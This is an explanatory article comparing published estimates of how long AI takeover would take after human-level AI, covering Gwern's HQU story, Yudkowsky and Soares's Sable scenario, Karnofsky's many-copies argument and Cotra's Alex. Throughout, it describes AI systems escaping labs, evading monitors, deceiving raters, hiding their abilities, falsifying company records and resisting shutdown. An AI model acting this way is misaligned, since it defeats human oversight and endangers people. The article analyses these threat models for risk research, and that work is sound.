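# The time between human-level AI and human disempowerment in takeover scenarios since 2022

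## What the interval measures, and why its start and end matter

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event, or a slow process, in which AI systems gain the power people now have over their own future. Writers on the subject usually place it after the arrival of human-level AI, which can do roughly the cognitive work of a skilled person. Many also expect it to require superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at essentially every cognitive task. They worry about disempowerment, a lasting state in which humans no longer decide what happens to them. Extinction is one form of disempowerment, but people could also live in that state for a long time.

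Since 2022, published estimates of the time between human-level AI and human disempowerment have ranged from days to a decade, and accounts of a gradual loss of control stretch to several decades. The length matters because governments could pass laws or negotiate treaties in ten years but not in a few days. The estimates differ partly because authors disagree about how AI will develop, and partly because they start and end the interval at different events, often without saying which.

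### Where the clock starts

The earliest of the usual starting points is AI that can do all coding. The *Timelines Forecast*, a companion to the forecasting group AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario AI 2027, defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The corresponding milestone in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the "Automated Coder", which fully automates coding.

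A later starting point is AI that can do all AI research. Authors who care about feedback loops like this one because from then on AI can improve AI with little human help. In most accounts, AI that can do all remote work, meaning any job a person could do from a laptop, comes later still. The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) can refer to any of these or to several weaker kinds of AI. The blogger Scott Alexander counts an AI as AGI once it is intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs (*My AI Opinions*, Astral Codex Ten).

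Such choices can move a date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent expected machines that outperform humans at every task by 2047, but full automation of labour only by 2116. The 69-year gap is partly explained by the fact that full automation requires businesses to put the machines to work. The review also reports that framing a single definition differently can shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

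The day a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, is distinct from the day people widely use it and the day it visibly changes the economy. Productivity gains from electricity in American factories lagged adoption by two to four decades, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. An author who starts the interval when the public first gets human-level AI will therefore report a shorter one than an author who starts it when the AI first exists in the laboratory, even if they agree about everything else.

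### Where the clock stops

The point of no return is the moment after which humans could no longer regain control, whether or not they have noticed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later led work on AI 2027, argues for ending the interval there. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, he argues that what matters to people trying to prevent a takeover is the last day on which they still could, which may come years before any AI takes power. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined to a sealed environment at its developer. Nobody knows how to make it pursue the goals its makers intend, rivals will soon build their own versions, and too little time remains to convince them of the danger. The takeover might take years more, but it is already too late to prevent it.

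His other examples need much weaker AI. In one, narrow systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In another, persuasion tools wreck public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously. In either case, the point of no return could arrive before human-level AI does, which would make the interval negative. Alexander's test is narrower. He considers the point passed once humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, either because it could do so at once or because AI controls so much of the government and economy that people can no longer coordinate a change of course.

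Kokotajlo allows that people might lose influence gradually over several years, in which case any single date would be chosen for convenience. The overt takeover, when AI systems openly seize power or attack, is easier to date. The death of most people is even easier to date, but in many scenarios it never happens.

An invented scenario shows how much the choice of start and end matters. In January 2030 a company's AI can do all of the company's coding. In January 2031 it can do all of the company's research, and in July 2031 it can do any remote job. By January 2032 copies of the system run the company's security and write the training code for their own successors. People can no longer dislodge them but don't know it. The copies still depend on people to run power stations and chip factories, so they wait. In July 2034, when they have enough robots to do this work, they seize power openly.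 By January 2036 most people are dead.

| Clock starts when AI can do | To the point of no return | To the overt takeover | To the death of most people |
|---|---|---|---|
| all coding | 2 years | 4½ years | 6 years |
| all AI research | 1 year | 3½ years | 5 years |
| all remote work | 6 months | 3 years | 4½ years |

Two people who believe every word of this story can still disagree about whether takeover would be fast, because one reports "six months" and the other "six years" after choosing different start and end points. The choice of start also changes the figure taken from published work. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and at most one more year to become significantly superhuman. The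 transition to significantly superhuman AI therefore takes up to about four years if it starts when AI can do 20% of jobs, or up to one year if it starts when AI can do all of them.

### Takeoff and the research multiplier

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. The older terms for its length come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* how long a machine would take to go from human level to radical superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom meant these categories to reflect which human responses would be feasible. He considered a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one.

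Later writers kept Bostrom's terms "fast" and "slow" but changed the lengths of time they describe. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, describes a "fast" view on which AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, and a "slow" view on which the world becomes unrecognisable within years after AI automates science. Both belong in Bostrom's moderate class. An author who expects a slow takeoff may therefore mean one that takes years rather than a century.

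Cotra also finds "AGI" and "superintelligence" too vague to mark the end of the interval. She prefers to ask how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year. Others use the time the economy takes to double in size. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the disagreements about AI risk, attributes to the economist Robin Hanson an expectation that the economy will come to double every few weeks or months, while its imagined sceptic expects doublings to take years or longer. None of these measures shows who is in control. People could lose control to large numbers of human-level systems before takeoff has gone far, or keep control for some time after it.

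Most arguments for a short takeoff depend on AI doing AI research. The research multiplier is how many times faster AI algorithms improve with AI doing the research than they would with humans alone. Dividing the time humans alone would need for a given improvement by the multiplier gives the time it would take with AI.

**calendar time = human-only research time ÷ research multiplier**

If human researchers would need ten years to make an improvement and the multiplier is 20, the improvement takes six months. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gives a central estimate of 19 years for humans, working on software alone, to get from an AI that matches the best human AI researchers to one that vastly exceeds them. The forecast sets the multiplier at 25 at the start of that step, and if it stayed there the step would take about nine months. The forecast's dates put the step at only three to four months,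 as one would expect if the multiplier keeps rising (it reaches 250 by the end).

The estimate is uncertain because the forecasters' 80% range for those 19 years runs from 2.3 to 380. Dividing that range by 25 gives anything from five weeks to fifteen years. The formula also covers only research, so if a scenario requires building a factory, the construction time has to be estimated separately.

### Three things that set the length

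The research speedup is one of three factors that explain most of the differences in the interval's length. The second is physical build-up, which means making robots, factories, chips, power plants and weapons. It matters because an AI that killed its human technicians before it had replacements would soon lose its own electricity. The third is human response, meaning how soon people notice a danger, decide what to do and act.

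Human response can lengthen the interval, as when regulators delay the use of AI, or shorten it, as when companies or armies hurry to hand over their work. The response also depends on the other two drivers, because they determine how quickly people have to react. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues pessimistically that rapid AI progress would present societies with hard decisions far faster than their institutions can normally handle, leaving little time for deliberation or trial and error.

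The choice of end point affects which factors determine the interval's length. An AI might pass the point of no return through research and human inattention alone, without robots. If the interval instead ends when most people are dead and the AI no longer needs them, it must include the time the AI takes to build the robots it needs.

The drivers can also run one after another or at the same time. If research takes eight months and the build-up takes three years, the total is three years and eight months in sequence, or three years if construction starts on the first day. Both totals assume that neither process changes the other, and the main dispute is about whether that is true.

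Planned Obsolescence describes a fast view in which research comes first and physical technology hardly advances in the meantime. The resulting AI is so capable that it needs only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, AI cannot start a strong feedback loop until machines have also automated the physical side of AI production, so research and industry advance together over years. On these accounts, doing the research first takes less time overall than advancing both together, because the completed research speeds up the building.

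The two views also differ in what outsiders would see. If research runs ahead of industry inside a few companies, there would be few physical warning signs until late. If industry has to grow alongside research, physical signs would appear before AI can do all the work of scientists, and people could react to them.

### Time until AGI, and time after it

A forecast of when AGI will arrive does not settle how soon the point of no return would follow. Alexander gives separate odds for each in Astral Codex Ten. He puts a 25% chance on AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. For the gap between AGI and the point of no return, he gives a 25% chance of less than three years, 50% of less than ten and 75% of less than fifty. He calls this second set a "hand-wavey" attempt to combine his odds on how quickly AI becomes superhuman and how quickly it spreads through the economy, so it deserves less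 weight than the exact figures suggest.

Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI risk expect AGI very early and a transformed world only long afterward. She adds that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a milder version of it in mind, which makes their expected takeoff look longer than it would from a stricter starting point. But she also notes that anyone who expects a slow takeoff will probably expect it to start later. These differences matter for preparation because societies can watch and adjust if AGI is near and its aftermath slow, whereas protections have to be in place beforehand if AGI is distant and its aftermath takes weeks.

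### What kind of claim an interval is

Some authors state an interval outright, as Alexander does with his median of ten years. Sometimes an author only gives dates in a story, and the reader has to subtract. Alexander's own most likely scenario has AGI in 2031 and a point of no return around the late 2030s or early 2040s, which implies roughly six to twelve years. Other intervals are calculated from an author's inputs, though the author never did the calculation, like the nine months from dividing 19 years by 25. Authors are less committed to implied and calculated intervals than to stated ones, since they may have picked a date in a story to suit the plot.

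Whether a work is a forecast or an illustrative story matters as much. A forecast attaches probabilities to outcomes, so events can eventually show whether the forecaster was well calibrated, whereas an illustrative story gives no probabilities. When Kokotajlo and Lifland announced AI 2027, a story that runs from automated coding to human extinction, they called it a "concrete scenario" and themselves "highly uncertain". Such a story can show that a sequence of events is coherent and expose a step that nobody had thought through, but it does not show that the sequence is likely. It gives a month for every event because the format requires one. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners use scenarios in a similar way, preparing for plausible and grave contingencies without first agreeing on the odds.

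Bostrom's case for a fast or moderate takeoff is a conditional argument that the interval will be short if certain premises hold. He treats the speed at which a machine's intelligence improves as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. He argues that effort will rise once AI reaches human level, and will rise faster after "crossover", the point at which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. If the difficulty does not grow much in the meantime, superintelligence follows within minutes to years.

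*Superintelligence 6* breaks the argument into ten steps and identifies the most controversial as the assumption that a high ratio of effort to difficulty either produces explosive growth by itself or means that crossover is already close. The guide does not accept the argument, and notes that research projects often attract more money and talent without coming to supply most of their own inputs. Anyone who shares that doubt has no reason to accept "minutes to years", even if the other nine steps are sound.

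## Takeover within days: Gwern and Yudkowsky in 2022, and Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025

Bostrom's argument implies a short interval but doesn't describe any events within it. In a March 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, an overnight experiment grows into an AI that controls the planet about a month later. In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which contains a takeover scenario lasting three years. They deliberately made the scenario slow and consider a far quicker version entirely plausible.

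### A month on Gwern's clock

The headings of Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* mark time from "1 Second" to "1 Century". At the start, a researcher at a fictional technology company starts an experiment in which a program searches by trial and error for better learning algorithms. The run is too small to fall under an international agreement on reporting large AI experiments, so he tells nobody and goes out for the evening. The system, HQU, trains on games, text and live websites.

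At three in the morning HQU's abilities jump, and it begins to understand itself as something that acts in a world. Its training texts include stories about Clippy, an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips. HQU notices that its situation resembles Clippy's, and that an AI that controlled its own computers could set its reward as high as it liked. It copies itself out of the company before the researcher wakes up.

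| Story's clock | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| First night | Jumps in ability and escapes | Sleep |
| Friday | Steals cryptocurrency | Nothing |
| Saturday | Buys computing power with the proceeds | Discover the theft after the money has gone |
| Sunday | Takes over about a billion devices | Nothing |
| Monday | Turns people against one another online and destroys a government AI that has detected it | Double-check the government AI's warning |
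| Tuesday | Trains a much larger successor | Start to cut off parts of the network |
| Wednesday | Continues training | A few experts grasp how much computing power it holds |
| Thursday | Brings the successor online | Shut down large parts of the internet |
| Second Friday | Matches the best humans at almost everything | Suffer a global recession |
| One month | Has made its computers safe from people and turns to space | |

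The headings for one year, one decade and one century have no text under them.

Gwern never states an interval, but several can be worked out from the story. The AI's final victory comes about a month after the first night, and about three weeks after the second Friday, when the AI matches the best people across nearly the whole range of abilities. The point of no return comes before that Friday. By the preceding Sunday, the AI has so many copies that Gwern describes it as practically immortal, so the interval from human-level AI to the point of no return is minus five days. The AI beats humanity while still worse than the best people at many things because it is good at finding flaws in software and can run an enormous number of copies.

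Most of the speed in Gwern's story comes from stolen computing power. He calculates that HQU used about 33,000 device-days, from 4,096 specialised chips running for one day, each worth at least eight ordinary devices. Half a billion devices working for a week supply 3.5 billion device-days, roughly 100,000 times as much. The AI holds the devices for only five days of that week, which lowers the factor to about 76,000. The largest earlier AI in the story used about a hundred times as much computing power as HQU, so the successor gets about a thousand times as much as any AI before it.

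The step from computing power to a trained model is the weak one. A billion phones and home computers exchange data slowly, and in the story each round of updates takes several hours. Gwern concedes that training a model of this size on such a network by ordinary methods would take so long that people would shut the network down first. He therefore has the AI discover a better training method, which cuts decades of training to days. He doesn't explain how an AI below human level could find in three days a method that human researchers had missed for years. If the discovery had taken months, the shutdown that began on Tuesday might have mattered.

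The weak human response shortens the story almost as much. Nobody watches the experiment at night or asks why one of its test episodes ran so long. The government's own AI detects the danger on Monday, but it is slow because its builders made it safe by splitting it into many weak models whose messages people can read. When it finally urges its overseers to push the emergency button, the managers who read the message lack the authority to do so. They are allowed to rerun the analysis, so they start a second run, but the rogue AI destroys the machine before that run finishes.

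By contrast, Gwern describes the physical build-up only briefly. Between the second Friday and the end of the month, the AI acquires swarms of tiny machines that kill people, but Gwern doesn't say who makes them, where, or how long the work takes.

The interval would also be years instead of days if the AI chose differently. Just after its escape, it exists as a single copy and doesn't know whether anyone has noticed. It estimates that if nobody has, lying low for "a few years or even decades" would give it better odds than trying to take power immediately. But one deletion would end it, so it acts quickly. Gwern calls this the biggest mistake it would ever make. With better information about its pursuers, the same AI would have waited.

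Gwern offers the story as an aid to imagination, built only from kinds of neural network and effects of scale that researchers already knew in 2022. In the story the AI gets lucky, since a system of HQU's size had a low probability of making the jump. When *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* appeared on the forum LessWrong, the commenter nostalgebraist, who had read many of the papers behind it, could not work out how HQU fitted together, including which part evolved and which part kept memories between tasks. Another commenter, LGS, complained that several of Gwern's many links did not support the claims attached to them, though nostalgebraist disputed LGS's reading of the paper given as an example. These doubts concern the first night, on which everything later depends, so even a reader who finds the later events convincing has little reason to think that an overnight experiment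 could start them.

### No stated interval in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (June 2022) doesn't estimate the time between human-level AI and takeover, and neither does the revised edition, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which adds an introduction. Three of the list's figures could be mistaken for such an estimate, but they measure other things. The game-playing program AlphaZero took "a day or so" to surpass everything people knew about Go. Yudkowsky expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can. He gives six months as an example of how soon a reckless competitor might catch up with a careful one.

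In Yudkowsky's most quoted image, everyone on Earth falls dead "within the same second". This is how an attack would look to its victims, but the AI might have spent any length of time preparing it. Yudkowsky does say that events will not naturally unfold at a pace that makes it easy to react. The list gives no number for the interval, but its three premises about capability gains, weapons and warning support a short one.

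One premise of Yudkowsky's argument is that AI will quickly surpass human ability by a wide margin. His first piece of evidence is AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, without using human games, so human knowledge did not limit it. He adds that a much smarter mind would need less evidence than people do to reach the same conclusion. Go is a limited example, because a computer can simulate it perfectly and play millions of games without waiting for results from the outside world. An AI studying materials or diseases has no such simulator and would have to wait for some of its results.

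Yudkowsky also uses human evolution, mainly to argue that many safety measures could fail together after a sharp gain in ability. In his account, the link between what evolution had selected for and what people wanted held when farming was introduced, about 40,000 years into humanity's 50,000-year rise. It broke later, when people gained a lot of new technology, including contraception, in one fast burst. The comparison gives little indication of calendar time, since he calls the burst fast only relative to natural selection.

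The premise about warning is that a hostile AI would show no sign of its real goals until it was nearly certain of victory, as Yudkowsky predicts in the introduction to the revised edition. Elsewhere in the list he argues that tests can't settle how capable an AI is, because it can mislead people about its abilities. In his account, the AI compares striking now with growing for another month, and strikes once the extra month is unlikely to change its plan.

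Secrecy shortens the part of the interval that people can see, but on its own it doesn't shorten the interval itself. It could make the interval much longer, since an AI that is still improving has a reason to wait. Secrecy also depends on the premise that capability grows quickly. If it grew slowly, weaker AIs would probably misjudge their chances and fail in public, and people would learn from the failures. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to Yudkowsky, thinks that AI will already have sped up human research a great deal before any AI can do what the list describes. According to Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, MIRI does not expect enough of a warning shot to justify waiting for one.

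The remaining premise, that an AI could obtain decisive weapons through laboratories that already exist, does the most to make days possible.

### Power without an industrial base

Yudkowsky argues that a powerful enough AI could skip the years it would take to build factories for an army. In his example, the AI uses the internet to get existing commercial laboratories and one unsuspecting person to produce the first parts of a microscopic machine that can build copies of itself. The copies spread around the world and kill everyone at once. MIRI's text presents this as a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and would probably find something better. Refuting this particular method therefore wouldn't refute the general claim, though that claim still requires some equally fast method.

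Any such route must replace human labor as well as defeat people, so an AI with only a weapon would have to wait until it had robots to keep its computers running. Self-copying machinery would do both, which is why it recurs in accounts of fast takeover.

How much time self-replicating machinery saves depends on its doubling time. One gram that doubles every hour becomes about a million tonnes after forty doublings, in less than two days. At one doubling a year, the same growth takes forty years. Bacteria can double every hour, but this arithmetic doesn't show that machines able to run an industry could.

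The AI would also need a design before any copying could start. The forum essay *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* raises the main objection, that nobody yet knows how the parts of such machines would interact with one another and with their surroundings, and that some of this knowledge can come only from new experiments. The AI would need good laboratories and a series of prototypes. If it needed thirty rounds of prototypes, the work would take a little over a day at an hour per round, or two and a half years at a month per round.

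Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this objection on the website for their book. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the ride to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster. Similarly, AIs that think a thousand times faster than people would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster.

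They then argue that thinking can replace much of the waiting. A clever AI might find the answer in old data, or devise a quicker test that is nearly as reliable. It could run many rough tests side by side, combine several questions in one complicated experiment, or build equipment that works faster than human technicians. It could also skip the tests by designing a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

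Human scientists use all of these methods, but the historical examples give less support to the case for takeover within days. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule after its researchers found better methods, but it still took thirteen years. Einstein completed the theory of general relativity in 1915, and astronomers tested it during the solar eclipse of 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a civilisation with spaceflight could have checked it in under a day by comparing clocks on satellites. But that civilisation would first have had to spend time building rockets and satellites, and the premise under discussion was that construction could be skipped.

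Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger case when they say that Einstein's theory was convincing before the eclipse, because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Some discoveries need very little new data, but nobody knows whether the same is true of inventing self-copying machines. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, proposes estimating how long a very capable AI would need to develop a specific technology and what resources it would use, and finds that almost nobody is doing this. For now, the length of the shortest scenarios depends on intuitions about how far thought can replace experiment. Evidence about the speed of existing factories and laboratories is relevant only to an AI that has to use them.

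In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander argues against dismissing short timelines. He thinks it is hard to choose honest probabilities for the steps involved that leave less than a 5 to 10% chance of the full catastrophe within a decade. A sceptic can still put the danger a century away by assuming several slow steps, including the years an AI might need to overcome people's initial advantages. Alexander's estimate covers ten years, and a takeover within days would require every step to be quick.

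### Sable's three years

The scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* begins with a company, Galvanic, that has just trained an AI system, Sable. Galvanic leaves it overnight on 200,000 chips to work on hard mathematical problems. SuperSummary's study guide to the book gives the lengths of the stages that follow.

| Stage | Length |
|---|---|
| Sable works on mathematics and slips past its monitors | 16 hours |
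| Galvanic retrains Sable and releases it to companies | Days |
| Sable steals a copy of itself and obtains its own computers | Not given |
| Copies collect money, human helpers and access to robots and laboratories | 2 months |
| Expansion continues until rival AIs become Sable's main worry | 3 months |
| Sable sabotages rivals and prepares a disease | Not given |
| A tenth of humanity dies after the outbreak | 6 months |
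| The disease returns and factories start making humanoid robots | 1 year |
| Robots replace more workers as deaths continue | 1 year |
| Sable becomes superintelligent and develops molecular machinery | About a week for the machinery |

The dated stages before superintelligence add up to 35 months. That fits the book's statement that Sable reaches superintelligence three years after leaving the laboratory, provided the undated stages are brief.

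On the first night, Sable could already prove the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but it holds back to avoid attention. Its sixteen hours of thought would take a person about 14,000 years, if each step were worth one English word. AI in Context, which retold the story as a video, quotes the pages describing this in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

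The time since human-level AI should therefore be counted from that night at the latest. The point of no return plausibly follows within days or weeks, once a stolen copy of Sable is running where nobody can watch it. People go on living for about three years. This timing is an interpretation of the plot, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't name a point of no return.

Sable takes much longer than Gwern's AI partly because it can't safely improve itself. Further training would change its goals, and it isn't clever enough to rewrite its own program by hand. It has the same difficulty controlling a successor's goals that Galvanic had with Sable's, so it waits three years, until it understands its own workings well enough to make a smarter version that wants the same things. Gwern's AI trains a replacement within a week, and the story doesn't raise this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect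 leave out the research feedback loop for most of their scenario, so readers who think real AIs would be less cautious, or would solve the problem sooner, should expect a shorter interval.

Sable is also delayed because it still needs people to run data centres and power supplies. It therefore spreads a disease for which it also supplies the treatment, so that it can decide who survives. This speeds up its plan, because with so many workers dead, people stop opposing automation and factories build the robots that will replace the remaining workers. Physical build-up limits Sable's pace for two of the three years. Once superintelligence arrives, physical work takes almost no time, as *AGI Ruin* assumes. According to SuperSummary, the first molecular factories take a week to develop and can then double as often as once an hour.

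Yudkowsky and Soares also had a literary reason for the slow pace. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* they explain that they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" from among the plausible ones, and that a faster story would have felt less believable. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as it could, and the plot would then have jumped from the start of the overnight run to superintelligence. Without the three-year middle, the story's only remaining dated events are a night's work and a week of molecular engineering, which suggests an interval of weeks or less. They give no figure for that interval.

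To show that history can leap like this, they point to the morning of 6 August 1945, when the world learned that an atomic bomb had fallen on Japan. The news was sudden, but the bomb had taken years of work and a large new industry, which governments had kept secret. The example supports the claim that the public can be taken by surprise, but not that a weapon quickly follows the knowledge of how to build it.

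Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers not to take the plot literally. According to SuperSummary, the coda of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents only the ending, in which humanity loses, as a prediction, and treats Sable's methods, Galvanic's precautions and the timing as speculation. On the book's website, they say they chose the setup because it was "plausible and easy to write". They take the final chapter more seriously. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call it their best guess at what physics allows, though they treat each named technology as speculative.

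They defend this mixture of confidence and doubt with chess. Nobody can predict the moves of Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player, but anyone can predict that it will win. The comparison is fair but limited. A player who is certain to lose may still last twenty moves or eighty, and both sides in chess start with equal pieces, whereas Sable starts with no factories and no legal standing. So we can infer little from the story's three years about how long they think a real takeover would take, though they do think it could be much quicker.

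What Sable does on the first night also depends on abilities that Yudkowsky and Soares gave it in advance. It has a long-term memory, it reasons in strings of numbers that people can't read, and it becomes smarter the more chips it uses at once. AI in Context removed or weakened these features in its video, partly to save time and partly to bring Sable closer to existing systems, so its Sable reasons in text and runs as many separate copies. The video's makers conclude that more capable versions of current technology might be enough for a dangerous scenario. That may be right, but readable reasoning gives Galvanic a better chance of catching the plan in the first sixteen hours. Those hours and the days before the release are when human attention could still make Sable's takeover last years instead of days.

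In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that preparation would achieve little once a superintelligence exists. Even in a world with secure computer networks and strict controls on biological laboratories, they think it would find another way, perhaps by founding a religion or by buying robots to build a secret laboratory. They think the last realistic chance to stop it comes before anyone builds it. But these alternatives are slower than ordering from an existing supplier. Someone could agree that better defences wouldn't change who wins and still expect them to delay human disempowerment by months or years. Yudkowsky and Soares say the added time would help only if people used it to change course.

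## Takeover by many human-level copies: Karnofsky and Cotra in 2022

Two essays from the summer of 2022 begin with an AI weaker than Sable, which could prove the Riemann Hypothesis on its first night. Their AI is human-level but runs as a very large number of copies. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, based his argument on the number of copies in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog, Cold Takes, in June 2022. A month later his colleague Ajeya Cotra followed one such system from its training to its coup in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. Neither essay gives a length for the takeover, but in both it depends heavily on how many copies people run and what they let the copies do.

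Karnofsky accepts the usual argument, in which a superintelligent AI invents weapons that no army can resist, but thinks the danger doesn't depend on it. By "defeat" he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes for the sake of argument that the systems want this and cooperate to achieve it, and defends the assumption about motive in a later essay, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (Cold Takes). Most writers still make superintelligence the decisive step. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Two of them expect a decisive loss of power, either to a rival state or to AI itself, and both expect it to come through superintelligence.

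### Counting the copies

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained a human-level system has enough to run a great many copies. Karnofsky estimates how many using figures from Cotra's earlier "biological anchors" report, which estimated the computing power needed for such a system by comparison with the human brain. He assumes that the system arrives around 2036 and can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer.

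1. Training the system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations.
2. Running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time.
4. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this is about 317 million years of work.

Karnofsky rounds the result to 300 million years, enough to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel, over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

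The calculation gives an amount of work, so the number of copies that can run at once depends on how long the training took. Chips that trained the system in a year can then run about 300 million copies at once, and chips that trained it in three months can run about 1.3 billion.

Both inputs are uncertain. Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run the system is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his figure for training compute is ten times the report's central estimate of what will be available in 2036. Using the central estimate for both gives about 3 million years of work. Over one year, that is still more workers than the US armed forces have, but less than a thousandth of the world's workforce, so the copies would have to multiply before their numbers gave them an advantage. Karnofsky notes that the report's central assumptions, taken together, would raise his count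 because they require much more training compute, which would also delay the system's arrival.

Memory may also limit the number of copies. Cotra estimates that storing a network with as much information as a human brain would take about 1,000 A100s, which were leading AI chips in 2021. Those chips could run the network about a hundred times faster than a brain works. At that speed, the compute in Karnofsky's example would support about 3 million copies, instead of 300 million at human speed. The total work would be the same, but the faster copies would sooner finish any job whose steps must be done in order, such as a long chain of reasoning.

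### What the copies do next

The Cold Takes essay starts with 300 million copies. They earn money to buy more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on each chip. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly produce a population of billions, but he gives no rate of growth. Matching the 5 billion people of working age would take about four doublings, which is four months if the number doubles every month or two years if it doubles every six months. Karnofsky also writes that it is "hard to say how quickly" such a workforce could invent technologies or make money.

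He expects people to spread most of the copies, because using them is profitable. Over time, companies let AI systems make high-level decisions and operate cars, robots and perhaps military drones. The systems mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. A few get caught misbehaving, but people keep using AI.

Most of the servers are in a few places, however, and an obvious revolt would let governments attack them or shut them down. The copies therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can run servers and factories without interference. He suggests several ways to get one:

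- They could recruit people, by persuasion, deception, threats or honest promises, to rent servers and buy land in their own names.
- They could break into the software of the company that runs them and make its records show ordinary work while they use the machines for their own purposes.
- If they already operate enough military equipment, they could defend some territory or make a deal with a government.

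From the headquarters, the AI systems make money, build more factories and develop weapons. They might also sell robots with hidden controls. Officials might notice unethical activity there without grasping its scale, and might hesitate to attack, as they would with a small country that could do serious damage in return. When the systems at the headquarters are strong enough to attack, AI systems elsewhere join in.

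Karnofsky thinks the situation is in many ways more dangerous if people are cautious and run only a few human-level systems. An AI that broke into enough servers to copy itself would then have a great deal of spare computing power available and few competitors for it. He describes this with Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". To an outsider, the growing number of copies might look like a group of people renting servers for financial trading.

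Karnofsky gives no duration for either case. His interval starts with AI that can do all remote work and ends with the physical defeat of humanity. He doesn't name a point of no return, but it would plausibly come when the AIs first hold a headquarters that no government dares to attack. In a 2023 interview excerpted in Good Ventures' *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, he said that much of the case for planning in advance relies on the theory that events could move much faster than anyone expects.

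### Alex at Magma

Cotra's essay adds the motive and the sequence of events that Karnofsky's calculation leaves out. Her fictional company, Magma, trains a model called Alex to do the computer work of a scientist. Alex learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people using computers. It then practises a wide range of tasks and receives a numerical reward for each, often from human raters. She argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this training method is enough to produce an AI scientist, and companies take only basic safety measures.

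During training, Alex learns how its raters think. An AI trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, she suggests, would have earned more reward by hiding evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun. Because Magma's raters also have blind spots, Alex gets the highest reward by appearing honest and obedient, and by deceiving them when it can do so safely. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". It does limited harm while Magma keeps Alex on its own servers and can shut it down or go back to an older version. After deployment, Alex gains power in five steps:

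1. Magma connects hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to the internet and gives them research work, such as designing chips, robots and AI training software.
2. The copies process information much faster than people. Their chips, profits and improvements to training allow Magma to run more copies and make each one more capable.
3. Magma's researchers lose track of the work. Cotra compares them to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened between then and 2022.
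4. The researchers can then judge Alex only by rough signs, such as whether profits are rising, so their rewards no longer guide its particular decisions.
5. As the copies grow stronger, a coup becomes more likely to succeed. Once Alex can expect more reward from a coup than from continuing to please people, it tries to take over, for example by seizing the data centre that records its rewards.

Cotra thinks the last step would also follow if Alex cared about something other than reward. Whatever its goals, it could probably achieve them better if people could no longer retrain it or switch it off. If it had come to care sincerely about people, it might leave them in charge, but she sees no reason to expect this by default, because an AI with almost any other goal would have behaved the same way during training.

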